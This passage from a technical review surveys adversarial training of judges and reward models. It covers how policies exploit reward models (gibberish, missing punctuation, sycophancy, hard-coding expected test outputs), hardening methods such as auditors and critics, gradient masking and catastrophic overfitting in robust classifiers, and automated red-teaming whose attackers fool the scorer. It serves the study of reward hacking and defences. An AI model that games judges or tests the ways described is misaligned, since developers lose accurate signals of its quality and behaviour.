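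A reward model trained on human preferences has no equivalent supply. Its data only record which of two old answers people preferred, so they can't establish whether a new kind of answer is good. The reward model's own score can't establish this either, because the score is what needs correcting. Developers could treat answers written by people as genuine and all of the policy's answers as fake, but this would train the policy to imitate people. The judge would then penalise an answer for being better than the human one as well as for being worse.

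In *DualHeads*, Zhu, Tsonis and colleagues (2026) show how much the results depend on the reference images that a judge learns to treat as genuine. They trained an image generator against two judges that both kept learning. One learned to predict an external score, such as whether a sign in the picture was spelled correctly. The other learned to tell generated images from reference images. When the reference images came from Nano Banana, a Google image model, instead of the generator's base model, the generator's spelling score stayed at 0.92, but its pictures became more photographic. In a separate task that scored the number, colour and position of objects, the same change lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.73.

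The pool thus determined most of what the external score didn't measure, and it affected some of what the score did measure. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the judge trained on the pool "cannot tell when the generator is exploiting the reward". Retraining the other judge wouldn't reveal exploitation either, because each update would teach it any flaw in the external score again. The experiment didn't include a frozen version of either judge, so it shows the effect of where the labels come from but not whether updating helps.

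People have to label answers when no program or pool of examples can supply the labels. Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step and 1% of them use an exploit that the judge always accepts. By Lyu and colleagues' timing formula, the exploit would take hold after about 107 steps. If people checked 20 random answers per step, they would have checked more than 2,000 answers by then and seen around 20 cases of the exploit. That might be enough to correct the judge, provided the checkers recognise the exploit. They may miss one that also fools people, and they would see fewer cases of a rarer one.

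### Leagues of agents and evaluators

A proposal called *oversight leagues* would deliberately train a judge and the agents it scores against each other. The idea comes from game-playing programs such as DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II in a league where the main players faced each other, their own earlier versions, and opponents trained to find their weaknesses. In an oversight league, the judge, or evaluator, takes the place of a main player. Agents train to get high scores from it, and it trains to score their outputs below examples that people have approved.

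A league could address several of the weaknesses in the experiments above. Keeping earlier agents in the league helps stop the evaluator from forgetting old exploits, and it helps for longer than a pool of stored answers would, because an old agent can adapt its exploit to the current evaluator. Agents whose only task is to find exploits may discover them before the policy that developers want to use does. The evaluator would also face harder opponents as it improved, so its ability might keep pace with the agents'.

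The main objection is that pressure from the agents need not lead the evaluator to the intended goal. The league rewards the evaluator for beating its current opponents, and many standards would let it win. Suppose the approved examples are correct proofs by professional mathematicians, and the agents submit flawed ones. An evaluator that checks the logic would win, but so would one that recognises the mathematicians' habits of notation. If the agents learn to copy the notation, the evaluator can switch to sentence length or the choice of examples, so both sides may become very sophisticated without the evaluator ever checking a proof.

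The problem gets worse when the agents succeed. The evaluator is still trained against an agent that writes a correct proof, so it gains by finding some reason to reject the proof. It can usually find one, just as Arjovsky and Bottou's newly trained discriminators could tell good-looking GAN images from real ones.

Defenders of the proposal can reply that superficial standards are easier for agents to satisfy, so in a long contest the agents should eventually meet them all, leaving the evaluator to judge only the real difference. That is plausible when the agents can copy every irrelevant feature of the approved examples, but less convincing when an irrelevant feature is harder to copy than the quality itself, or when agents and evaluator are weak in the same area and neither has reason to explore it.

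Labeling the agents' own outputs would help more than running the contest longer. If a trusted checker marks some of the agents' proofs as correct, an evaluator that rejects those proofs for their notation loses reward. A league could get more from each label by selecting outputs that evaluators disagree on, but people or a reliable program would still have to decide which ones are good.

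## Experiments that make the judge harder to fool

Retraining a judge on current outputs corrects an exploit only after the policy has started using it. Developers can also look for exploits beforehand and train the judge to reject them, add a second checker, or combine several judges. A judge that rejects known exploits may still accept new ones, so the most informative tests are a new search for exploits or a new training run against the strengthened judge.

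### Training on exploits found in advance

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, found exploits without asking people to label them. They took two reward models, R₁ and R₂, and trained an attack policy to write answers that the first scores highly and the second scores badly. The attack policy's reward was

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - \lambda R_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T \\ R_1 - C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

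T is the average score that R₁ gives an ordinary model's answers to the same prompt, and C makes any answer that scores below T a worse choice. The weight λ was between 8 and 12. With λ = 8 and T = 0, an answer that scores 1 on the first model and −2 on the second earns 1 − 8 × (−2) = 17, while an answer that scores 1 on both earns 1 − 8 × 1 = −7.

Disagreement between reward models is a useful sign of low quality only when it is large. Its correlation with the score of a trusted larger reward model was −0.05 on ordinary answers and −0.70 on the attack policy's answers. Bukharin and colleagues therefore kept only answers with unusually large disagreement. They paired each one with an above-average ordinary answer and trained a new reward model to prefer the ordinary one.

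The attack worked on three leading reward models. Human raters judged the attack's answer worse in 79% to 100% of pairs. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation.

About 1,000 of these pairs gave the best results, and adding more made the final policies worse, perhaps because the exploits were too similar. After two rounds of attack and retraining, the attack stopped working. When Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies against the hardened reward model, the policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against a conventional one. The reward model's accuracy on a standard benchmark barely changed (84.0% versus 83.3%), and the procedure took three times as much computation.

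This is a fairly good test, because both the attack policy and the ordinary policy could adapt to the hardened judge. But each new attack used the same search for disagreement, so it would miss any exploit that both reward models accept. The two- to threefold increase in steps also suggests that hardening the judge delays over-optimisation rather than preventing it.

Other methods find their training examples differently. Pathmanathan and Huang, in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model's own scores to steer text generation towards answers that the reward model misjudges. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a step-by-step checker against an opponent model.

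### Does hardening against one attack help against others?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained reward models on several kinds of altered text at once. The main rule was that an altered answer should not score higher than the original. They then attacked each model by editing a rejected answer until it outscored the preferred one, testing 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps. The averages below count a failed attack as 512 steps. When the attack inserted sentences, any increase in the score counted as a success.

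| Attack | Success against ordinary model | Average steps | Success against hardened model | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and repeated or swapped words | 93.3% | 98 | 62.7% | 276 |
| Word swaps chosen with gradients | 95.3% | 94 | 64.7% | 272 |
| Word swaps that a language model finds plausible | 99.3% | 49 | 97.0% | 83 |
| Inserting an unrelated sentence | 2.3% | – | 0.03% | – |

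Hardening the judge made exploits harder to find, but a long enough search usually still found one. Plausible word swaps, which need no access to the judge's parameters, succeeded nearly as often as they had before hardening.

Protection against one attack often didn't carry over to another. Training only on gradient-guided swaps left the success rate of inserted sentences at 2.0%. Training only on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.03%, but gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 92% of the time.

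Tamber and colleagues also trained policies against the reward models. Those trained against a hardened reward model drifted less from the reference model, and a language-model judge slightly preferred them. It chose the policy from the medium-hardened reward model in 46.1% of comparisons and the policy from the ordinary one in 39.9%, with the rest tied. With a weaker KL penalty, the split was 46.3% to 42.6%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference between medium and high hardening was not.

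The high-strength reward model predicted preferences on ordinary data less accurately than the unhardened one, yet it produced better policies. This is further evidence that accuracy on ordinary data doesn't measure how safe a judge is to train against. The smaller drift is harder to interpret, since a policy can drift less because it finds fewer exploits or because it learns less.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) reports a more discouraging result. The researchers started with a list of 20 habits that a policy picked up while training to reply as a clinical counsellor, such as asking several questions at once. They built about 15,000 pairs of replies with and without these habits, added them to about 30,000 original training examples, and retrained the reward model. A policy trained against the retrained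 model improved on an outside benchmark, then declined again while its reward kept rising. Most of the habits it learned were new.

Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds, while Baldo and colleagues' policy found new exploits after one round. These results are compatible, because an attack that looks for one kind of failure can run out of examples while ordinary training still finds other failures. Similarly, when Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a policy exploited, the policy soon exploited another.

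### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' own remedy, Dynalize, keeps the reward model unchanged and subtracts penalties from its scores for habits that appear during training. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores, looks for undesirable patterns that training is reinforcing, and writes at most one new penalty. A smaller language model then checks every response against all active penalties, and each match lowers the reward by 0.5 points. A response that scores 1.2 but matches two penalties gets a reward of 0.2, less than a response that scores 0.9 and matches none. A penalty expires once no sampled response triggers it.

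They tested the method on counselling and on short stories, using outside benchmarks as the hidden measure:

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Reward model with Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies eventually started with "Okay", and nearly all the stories contained the word "galactic". One such reply or story would be harmless, so a judge that scores each response separately is unlikely to mark it down. The language model that writes the penalties is given many responses at once, so it can detect the repetition, much as minibatch features let a GAN's discriminator detect a lack of variety.

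GLM 5.2, the language model that wrote the penalties, also graded the counselling benchmark, so the policy could have been learning to write replies that GLM 5.2 rates highly. With a different grader, Kimi K3, the final scores were 3.54 without Dynalize and 4.06 with it, which makes this explanation less likely. Much of the gain is in how natural and unrepetitive the replies are. The score for this rose from 2.52 to 3.66 late in training, while the score for clinical accuracy rose only from 3.54 to 3.73.

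The policy trained against the penalties for 200 steps, so it had a chance to adapt, and the penalties could change in response. Scores still fell slightly from their peak. The method can only penalise exploits that are already visible in the responses and that the penalty writer recognises as undesirable. Lyu and colleagues also fooled the model that checks for matches, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with a lone bracket. That was a different task from checking for a described habit, but nobody has trained an attacker specifically to evade these checks.

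### An auditor that reads the judge's internal state

A reward model computes thousands of internal values to produce a single score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network, the Auditor, to detect exploits from these values. A second model, the Hacker, learns to write answers that a frozen reward model scores highly and the Auditor rates as genuine.

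The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Preferred answers from the original data serve as the genuine ones. A high-scoring answer from the Hacker might be good, so Beigi and colleagues ranked the Hacker's answers by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

G measures how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer. C compares the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred answer, in the reward model's internal space, with the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's. An answer that scores very highly but lies in a different direction from the preferred one counts as a likely exploit.

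In the second stage, they froze the Auditor and trained a new policy on the reward model's score R multiplied by A^γ, where A is the Auditor's estimated probability that the answer is genuine and γ was 2 or 3. On a test set of high-scoring answers, A averaged 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With γ = 2, an answer with A = 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with A = 0.21 keeps 4%. The formula assumes that scores are positive, because multiplying a negative score by A^γ would raise it.

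The table gives results for one of three language models. Sycophancy is how often the model gave up a correct answer when a user disagreed. Gaming is the share of programs that exploited visible tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. The last column is the share of problems solved on hidden tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Gaming | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
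| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Bukharin and colleagues' method | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The last two rows use the same Hacker, so the gap between them measures what the Auditor adds. This advantage more likely comes from the information in the internal values, or from how severely the formula cuts the reward, than from checking answers throughout training. Beigi and colleagues credit the continued checking and call retraining a one-time fix. Their explanation is unconvincing because the retrained reward model also scores every answer, and the Auditor is frozen too, so the product of the two scores is still a frozen judge.

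The new policy could adapt to the combined score, but Beigi and colleagues did not train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor. In a side experiment, they trained the Hacker on the combined score, and its yield of verified exploits was 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the usual Hacker. So the combined score seems to reduce exploits but not eliminate them, although the Auditor was probably still learning at that point.

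The Auditor also did poorly on kinds of exploit it hadn't been trained on. After training on sycophancy or overlong answers, it ranked a genuine program above a gamed one only 55% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### A critic whose objections get checked

An evaluator in an oversight league can win by rejecting good work for a superficial reason. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by checking the evaluator's objections. A generator writes an answer, and a critic names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false date or an input on which a program fails. An external validator then checks that one point. If the error is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0; otherwise, the rewards are reversed.

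An answer is fully correct only if it meets every criterion, so the criterion it does worst on determines whether it passes. An ideal critic would always choose that criterion, and checking it alone would be as good as checking them all. A real critic has to learn where the generator makes mistakes. In one run, the generator got slightly worse at first because the critic's early objections were poor.

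The validator checked claims in eight-sentence biographies against Wikipedia. An 8-billion-parameter generator raised its share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. A generator trained against a fixed reward model reached only 72.3%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues then froze the critic in a comparison with a 4-billion-parameter generator:

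| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |
| Updated critic, random verdicts from the validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |

The generator trained with the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than the one trained with the updated critic, partly because it included fewer facts. The generator trained with the updated critic included more correct facts than it had before training. The share of correct facts is itself a proxy, and using it to choose between the two generators would have favored the less informative biographies.

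On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% as the generator adapted, while the updated critic's share stayed above 39%. Final scores on a standard test differed by only two of its 164 problems (92.1% versus 93.3%).

In RLAC, both networks adapt to each other, so it meets the requirement for a fresh optimiser better than most of these remedies. The validator stays fixed, though, and the experiment with random verdicts shows how much RLAC depends on it. The method reduces the number of checks a developer needs, but those checks must still be reliable.

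### Why several judges help only if their errors differ

Averaging several reward models takes fewer resources. Suppose each judge's score is the true value plus a shared error and an error of its own, both with a standard deviation of 1. One judge's total error has a standard deviation of 1.41. Averaging 25 judges lowers this only to 1.02, because it cancels most of the individual errors but none of the shared error.

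*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the trained policy. If the judges have no shared bias, the true reward of a policy trained on the average of n judges approaches the best achievable value, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If they share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best under the biased score.

Real reward models share many errors because developers often train them from the same starting model on the same preferences. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models pretrained separately differed more and made better ensembles than models that differed only in their final training on preferences. Even so, all members of an ensemble rewarded many of the same exploits, so the ensemble was as vulnerable to those exploits as a single judge.

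Beigi and colleagues' results fit this account. Their policy trained directly on the average of several reward models, so it could adapt to the whole ensemble. Sycophancy fell from 67.6% to 49.8% but was still far above the 34.1% before training. People tend to like being agreed with, so reward models trained on their preferences probably share that bias.

### Keeping the evaluation secret

A developer who knows exactly what a test contains can train for the test and neglect everything else. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this as a game between an evaluator and a model developer, who may each know of tasks that the other doesn't. It proves that an evaluator who publishes a fixed set of tasks that leaves some out can't guarantee the best outcome for society, because a developer gains nothing by improving on the missing tasks.

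Their alternative is to draw tasks at random and keep them secret until the developer has chosen a model. Suppose ten tasks matter equally and the evaluator can test only four. If the four are public, the developer trains for those. If they are secret and the developer thinks any of the ten might come up, it does best by training for all ten. The method works here because the developer overestimates what the evaluator can test. How much society loses depends on how far the developer's beliefs about the test differ from the tasks' real importance.

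Secrecy makes scores noisier. If scores on different tasks have variance σ², the average over k randomly drawn tasks has variance of about σ²/k when k is a small part of the pool. For example, if the standard deviation between tasks is 20 points, a score based on one task has a standard deviation of 20 points, and a score based on 25 tasks has one of about 4.

Using more tasks per round reduces the noise but reveals the test faster. Truong and colleagues derived an upper bound on the resulting loss that is proportional to

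$$\frac{kt}{kt + N}$$

after t rounds, where N is the number of tasks that matter. With 400 tasks, the bound reaches half its maximum after 400 rounds at one task per round, but after only 16 rounds at 25 per round. An evaluator can counteract this by finding gaps in the test and adding tasks to fill them. In simulations based on a public benchmark, the worst results came from revealing many tasks and updating rarely, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks.

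The simulated developer adapts to what it learns, but it is idealised, and the study did not test real companies. The result also doesn't transfer directly to a judge that supplies rewards. If training picks one of several judges at random for each answer, the policy's expected reward is the average of their scores, so the random choice works like an ensemble. A policy in ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need to predict which judge comes next. Secrecy is more useful for protecting a hidden measure, but this protection wears off if developers repeatedly use that measure to choose between models.

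### A frozen judge that produced recognisable images

Optimising against a frozen judge can produce sensible results, even when the optimiser can use the judge's gradients. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) made images by raising one frozen robust classifier's score for a chosen category, such as a breed of dog. The images showed recognisable animals and objects, whereas Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune had obtained static and abstract patterns by maximising an ordinary classifier's score.

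In one experiment, the classifier was harder to fool because researchers had trained it on images with small, deliberately misleading changes. An ordinary classifier can rely on faint patterns that people don't notice, so an optimiser can raise its score by adding those patterns. If small changes can't move the score much, the optimiser has to make large ones, such as adding fur or stripes. The slope limit on the critic in a Wasserstein GAN works in a similar way.

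Their method also kept the search close to real images. Each image started from a blurry random seed with roughly the colours and layout typical of its category, and the optimiser then took 60 small steps. The seeds supplied variety, so the method had no generator that could collapse onto one output. The limit on steps can't be the whole explanation, because in another demonstration they started from real photographs and took 500 steps, and the results still resembled the target categories.

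On a large collection with 1,000 categories, the images had a higher Inception Score than those of BigGAN, a leading GAN at the time (259 against 233), but a much worse FID (36.0 against 7.4). Santurkar and colleagues explain that Inception Score is higher for images that another classifier labels confidently, and images optimised against one classifier tend to get confident labels from others. The high Inception Score may therefore be partly an exploit. FID is probably the better hidden measure here, because it compares the whole set of generated images with a set of real ones.

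Resistance to small changes also doesn't ensure that a classifier uses the right features, so the causal variant of Goodhart's law can still occur. One classifier trained to tell horses from zebras had apparently learned to associate horses with blue sky. When Santurkar and colleagues used it to turn zebras into horses, the results were not convincing. A blue sky is a large, visible feature, so training against small changes wouldn't stop a classifier from relying on it.

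The experiment shows that optimising against a frozen judge doesn't have to end in nonsense. The optimiser had full access to the classifier's gradients, although it ran for a limited number of steps. But the goal was only to produce recognisable members of a category, which is much easier than matching the full distribution of real images or writing correct answers.

The method also seems to carry over poorly to language, where replacing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Tamber and colleagues tried the closest equivalent for a reward model, training it on small shifts in the numbers that represent each word. This only lowered the success rate of attacks with typing errors and swapped words from 93% to 89%.

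## Robustness training: models that defeat a weak attack and attackers that fool the scorer

"Adversarial training" can also mean training a classifier on inputs that an attack has altered, so that it learns to label them correctly anyway. Santurkar and colleagues' robust classifier was trained this way. This kind of training usually has no generator or learned judge, but the training score depends on how effective the attack is, so the classifier can improve its score by making the attack less effective.

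### The attack as a proxy for the worst possible change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express the goal as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the classifier's parameters. The loss L is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The set S contains the allowed changes δ, usually all those that shift each colour value by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, ε is usually 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. The inner maximization finds the worst allowed change to each image, and the outer minimization finds the classifier that does best under those changes.

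Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, note that finding the worst change exactly is NP-hard, so training has to use an attack that approximates it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) shifts every colour value by ε, the largest shift allowed, in whichever direction raises the loss according to the slope at the original image. If the loss is linear in the pixels, no other allowed change raises it more. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps, recalculates the slope after each one, and trims any total shift larger than ε back to ε. It finds changes that raise the loss more, but takes much more computation.

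The training loss is the loss the attack finds, which can be lower than the worst-case loss but never higher. A classifier can therefore lower its training loss either by reducing the worst-case loss, which is the true objective, or by making the attack fall further short of it. The second is possible because the attack uses the classifier's own gradient, so every update to the classifier also changes the attack.

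Suppose one pixel may shift by up to 8 in either direction. The loss is 0.1 at the original value, rises to 3 at +4, and falls back to 0.1 at +8. FGSM follows the initial upward slope in a single step to +8, where the loss is low again. PGD with steps of 2 reaches the peak at +4. The classifier therefore looks almost perfect under FGSM, although half of the allowed change is enough to fool it.

PGD seems to be a much better proxy. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses for each image were close together. Much worse changes might still exist, but gradient searches apparently don't find them easily. Their CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with seven-step PGD, labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. When they trained with FGSM and a large ε, the classifiers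 had no robustness to PGD.

### Gradient masking

A classifier *masks* its gradient when following the gradient at an image no longer leads an attack to the changes that would fool the classifier. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) found this in a classifier that Kurakin and others had trained for an earlier paper. They had used a one-step attack to train it on ImageNet, a large image collection with 1,000 categories. The 2017 paper compared this failure with reward hacking, citing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

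| Test | Error, ordinary classifier | Error, adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One-step attack used in training | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| Same attack after a small random step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Worst attack transferred from other models | 51.2% | 40.8% |

Under the training attack, the second classifier looked almost as accurate as it was on unaltered images. Adding a random step before the gradient step, within the same total limit, more than doubled its error. This did more damage than an attack with two gradient steps (58.3%), so a random first step was more useful than following the slope right next to the image.

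Tramèr and colleagues showed that the classifier had also made the attack itself weaker. When they tested attack images made with it on an ordinary classifier, the error rate was 36.4%, compared with 43.8% for images made with another undefended model. Simple overfitting to the training examples wouldn't explain why those examples were also easier for a different classifier.

The remedy was to take some of the changes made to training images from other models with fixed parameters, because the classifier can't weaken changes that don't depend on its own gradient. The worst error under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to about 34%, while error on unaltered images rose by about two points. But the classifier remained about as vulnerable as before to strong attacks that used its own gradient, so the method mainly helps when an attacker can't access the model.

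Designers can also build masking into a defence, often without meaning to. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences presented at one machine learning conference as resistant to attackers with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients. Some included steps with no useful derivative, some added randomness, and others ran such long calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. Athalye and colleagues replaced the missing derivatives with approximations, averaged over the randomness and reformulated the long calculations. Six of the seven defences fell to between 0% and 9% accuracy, excluding any adversarial training combined with them, and the seventh fell to 55%. The two that didn't rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training, and one of them, Mądry and colleagues' method, kept 47% accuracy.

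Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs, including a one-step attack beating a multi-step one and an attack without access to the gradient beating one that has it. Allowing larger changes should make an attack more successful, and an attack with no limit on the size of its changes should always succeed. Researchers still use these tests, for example in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026).

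Ordinary rounding can also mask gradients. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers trained on voting data that became so confident that some gradients rounded to exactly zero. A modified loss function restored a usable gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One resisted attacks that used its true gradient but failed against attacks that used an approximate one. Another, which reconstructed more realistic images, resisted both. A defence that survives one kind of attack may therefore only be masking its gradient, and checking this requires an attack designed for that defence.

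### Catastrophic overfitting

Because PGD is slow, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM and tried starting it from a random point within the allowed range. On CIFAR-10 with ε at 8, this nearly matched multi-step training in about a fifth of the time. But some versions failed completely:

| Training attack | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under 50-step PGD |
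|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image, step of 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, step of 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues called this *catastrophic overfitting*. The classifier becomes fairly robust, then loses all its robustness to PGD within a couple of passes through the data (epochs), but still resists FGSM. Accuracy on unaltered images doesn't reveal this, and the version with the highest accuracy here had no robustness. They could detect the collapse by running a five-step PGD attack on a single batch after each epoch. Stopping training at that point left the first version in the table with 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

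In one collapse that Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% around epoch 23, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured *gradient alignment*, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random nearby point. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, so the gradient at the image no longer indicated where the loss was high.

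Wong and colleagues thought a random start helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing every PGD change to the limits of the allowed range, which removed that variety. Training still worked (50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD). They then reduced the step of plain FGSM, without randomness, from 8 to 7. With early stopping, this reached 45.35%, almost the same as the random start (45.60%). A random start therefore seems to help mainly because it makes the average change smaller, which keeps the attack where a linear approximation is still accurate. It stops helping when ε is larger, and at 10, accuracy under PGD was zero again.

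Collapse occurred even in a network with one layer and four filters, where a single filter turned into an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't trace the collapse to particular filters, so they added GradAlign, a penalty for low alignment. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at an ε of 32, but made training about three times slower than plain FGSM.

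### Recent explanations and cures

Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe collapse as overfitting to the step size. When they varied the FGSM step size on a collapsed classifier, accuracy was very low at some sizes and very high at others, including sizes close to the one used in training. The one-pixel example has the same pattern, with a low loss at +8 and a high one at +4. Their method varies the step size and adapts it to the curvature of the loss. They estimate the curvature from two gradients that training already calculates, so the estimate adds almost no computation. In one run, it started to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

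Varying the step size can help a one-step attack. This doesn't contradict Andriushchenko and Flammarion's result, because their unvaried examples came from PGD, which had already searched for a high loss over several steps.

*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares a collapsed classifier to one with a backdoor, where a small added pattern triggers a particular answer. FGSM uses the correct label to calculate its change to an image, so the change can contain a clue to that label. A classifier that learns to use the clue no longer has to resist the change. One collapsed classifier labelled 76.62% of images correctly under FGSM and none under ten-step PGD. Fine-tuning on unaltered images reversed the collapse only briefly, while penalizing weights far from their layer's average prevented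 it more reliably.

These accounts explain how a classifier can pass the training attack without being robust, but not why training never returns to the robust solution. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved a classifier every 100 batches as its robustness collapsed. Between two saved versions, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on unaltered images rose from 73% to 80%. A classifier that used a running average of the weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

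Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones and recalculated the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Because the loss is so similar for both sets of weights, training barely pushes the classifier back. If Pan is right, catastrophic overfitting is partly random drift in a direction where the proxy barely changes. Robustness may therefore disappear with little of the pressure towards a high score that Goodhart's law usually involves.

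That is hard to reconcile with the jump in FGSM accuracy that Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw, since doubling the accuracy should lower the loss considerably. Pan's training used strong label smoothing, which may make the gain look smaller because it keeps the loss well above zero even for correct answers. Both processes could also contribute, with drift starting the collapse and the easier FGSM examples sustaining it.

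Pan's remedy is to check accuracy under ten-step PGD after each epoch and reset the weights to their running average if accuracy is more than 8 points below its best. This threshold lies between the largest drop in healthy runs, 6.5 points, and the smallest drop in the first bad epoch of a collapse, 9.6 points. On one run with a threshold of 8, the classifier finished with 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks. With a threshold of 10, the same run finished at 7.94% because the reset came one epoch later, when the average was already damaged.

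All four CIFAR-10 runs with the reset avoided collapse, whereas half of the runs without it failed. The runs with the reset averaged 50.45%, about the same as a multi-step method with weight averaging (50.49%), and took roughly half as long as ordinary PGD training. But with only four runs, Pan calculates that the collapse rate could still be as high as 53%. The reset doesn't work for plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts there too.

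The check is itself a proxy, so it has to use a strong enough attack. During one collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while ten-step PGD was defeating the classifier. In another failed run, even accuracy on the ten-step check stayed high after the classifier had lost its robustness on the test images.

### Attackers that fool the scorer of their success

Developers *red-team* a model by trying to make it misbehave, then fixing the weaknesses they find. Automated red-teaming often uses three models. An attacker writes a prompt, the target answers it, and a scorer decides whether the answer counts as misbehaviour. Reinforcement learning then trains the attacker, using the scorer's verdict as the reward. The attacker can get this reward by making the target misbehave, or by producing an exchange that the scorer wrongly labels as misbehaviour.

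False successes matter most when the target is well defended. If 20 of 1,000 attacks really work and the scorer wrongly credits 5% of the other 980, it reports 69 successes, of which 49, or 71%, are false. If developers improve the target until only two attacks work, 96% of reported successes are false. The attacker then learns mostly from the scorer's mistakes, much as Lyu and colleagues' policies learned exploits only on problems they could rarely solve.

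*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors at an Australian bank. The attacker writes 12 attacks for each goal, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores each of the target's replies from 0 to 1 for compliance with the bank's policy. The attacker's reward for each attack is 1 minus this score, which is then compared with the average reward for the same goal.

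They found two kinds of false success. In one task, the attacker has to include a piece of personal information in a text without a detector noticing it. Leaving the information out, or changing a digit, also gets past the detector, so the training program checks that the exact information is present before it gives a reward. This check can make mistakes, because an attacker may legitimately disguise the information with unusual characters. On 800 texts written by the attacker, the best checker they compared, a commercial model called Jev, wrongly accepted 2.5% of the texts without the information and wrongly rejected 3.0% of those that contained it.

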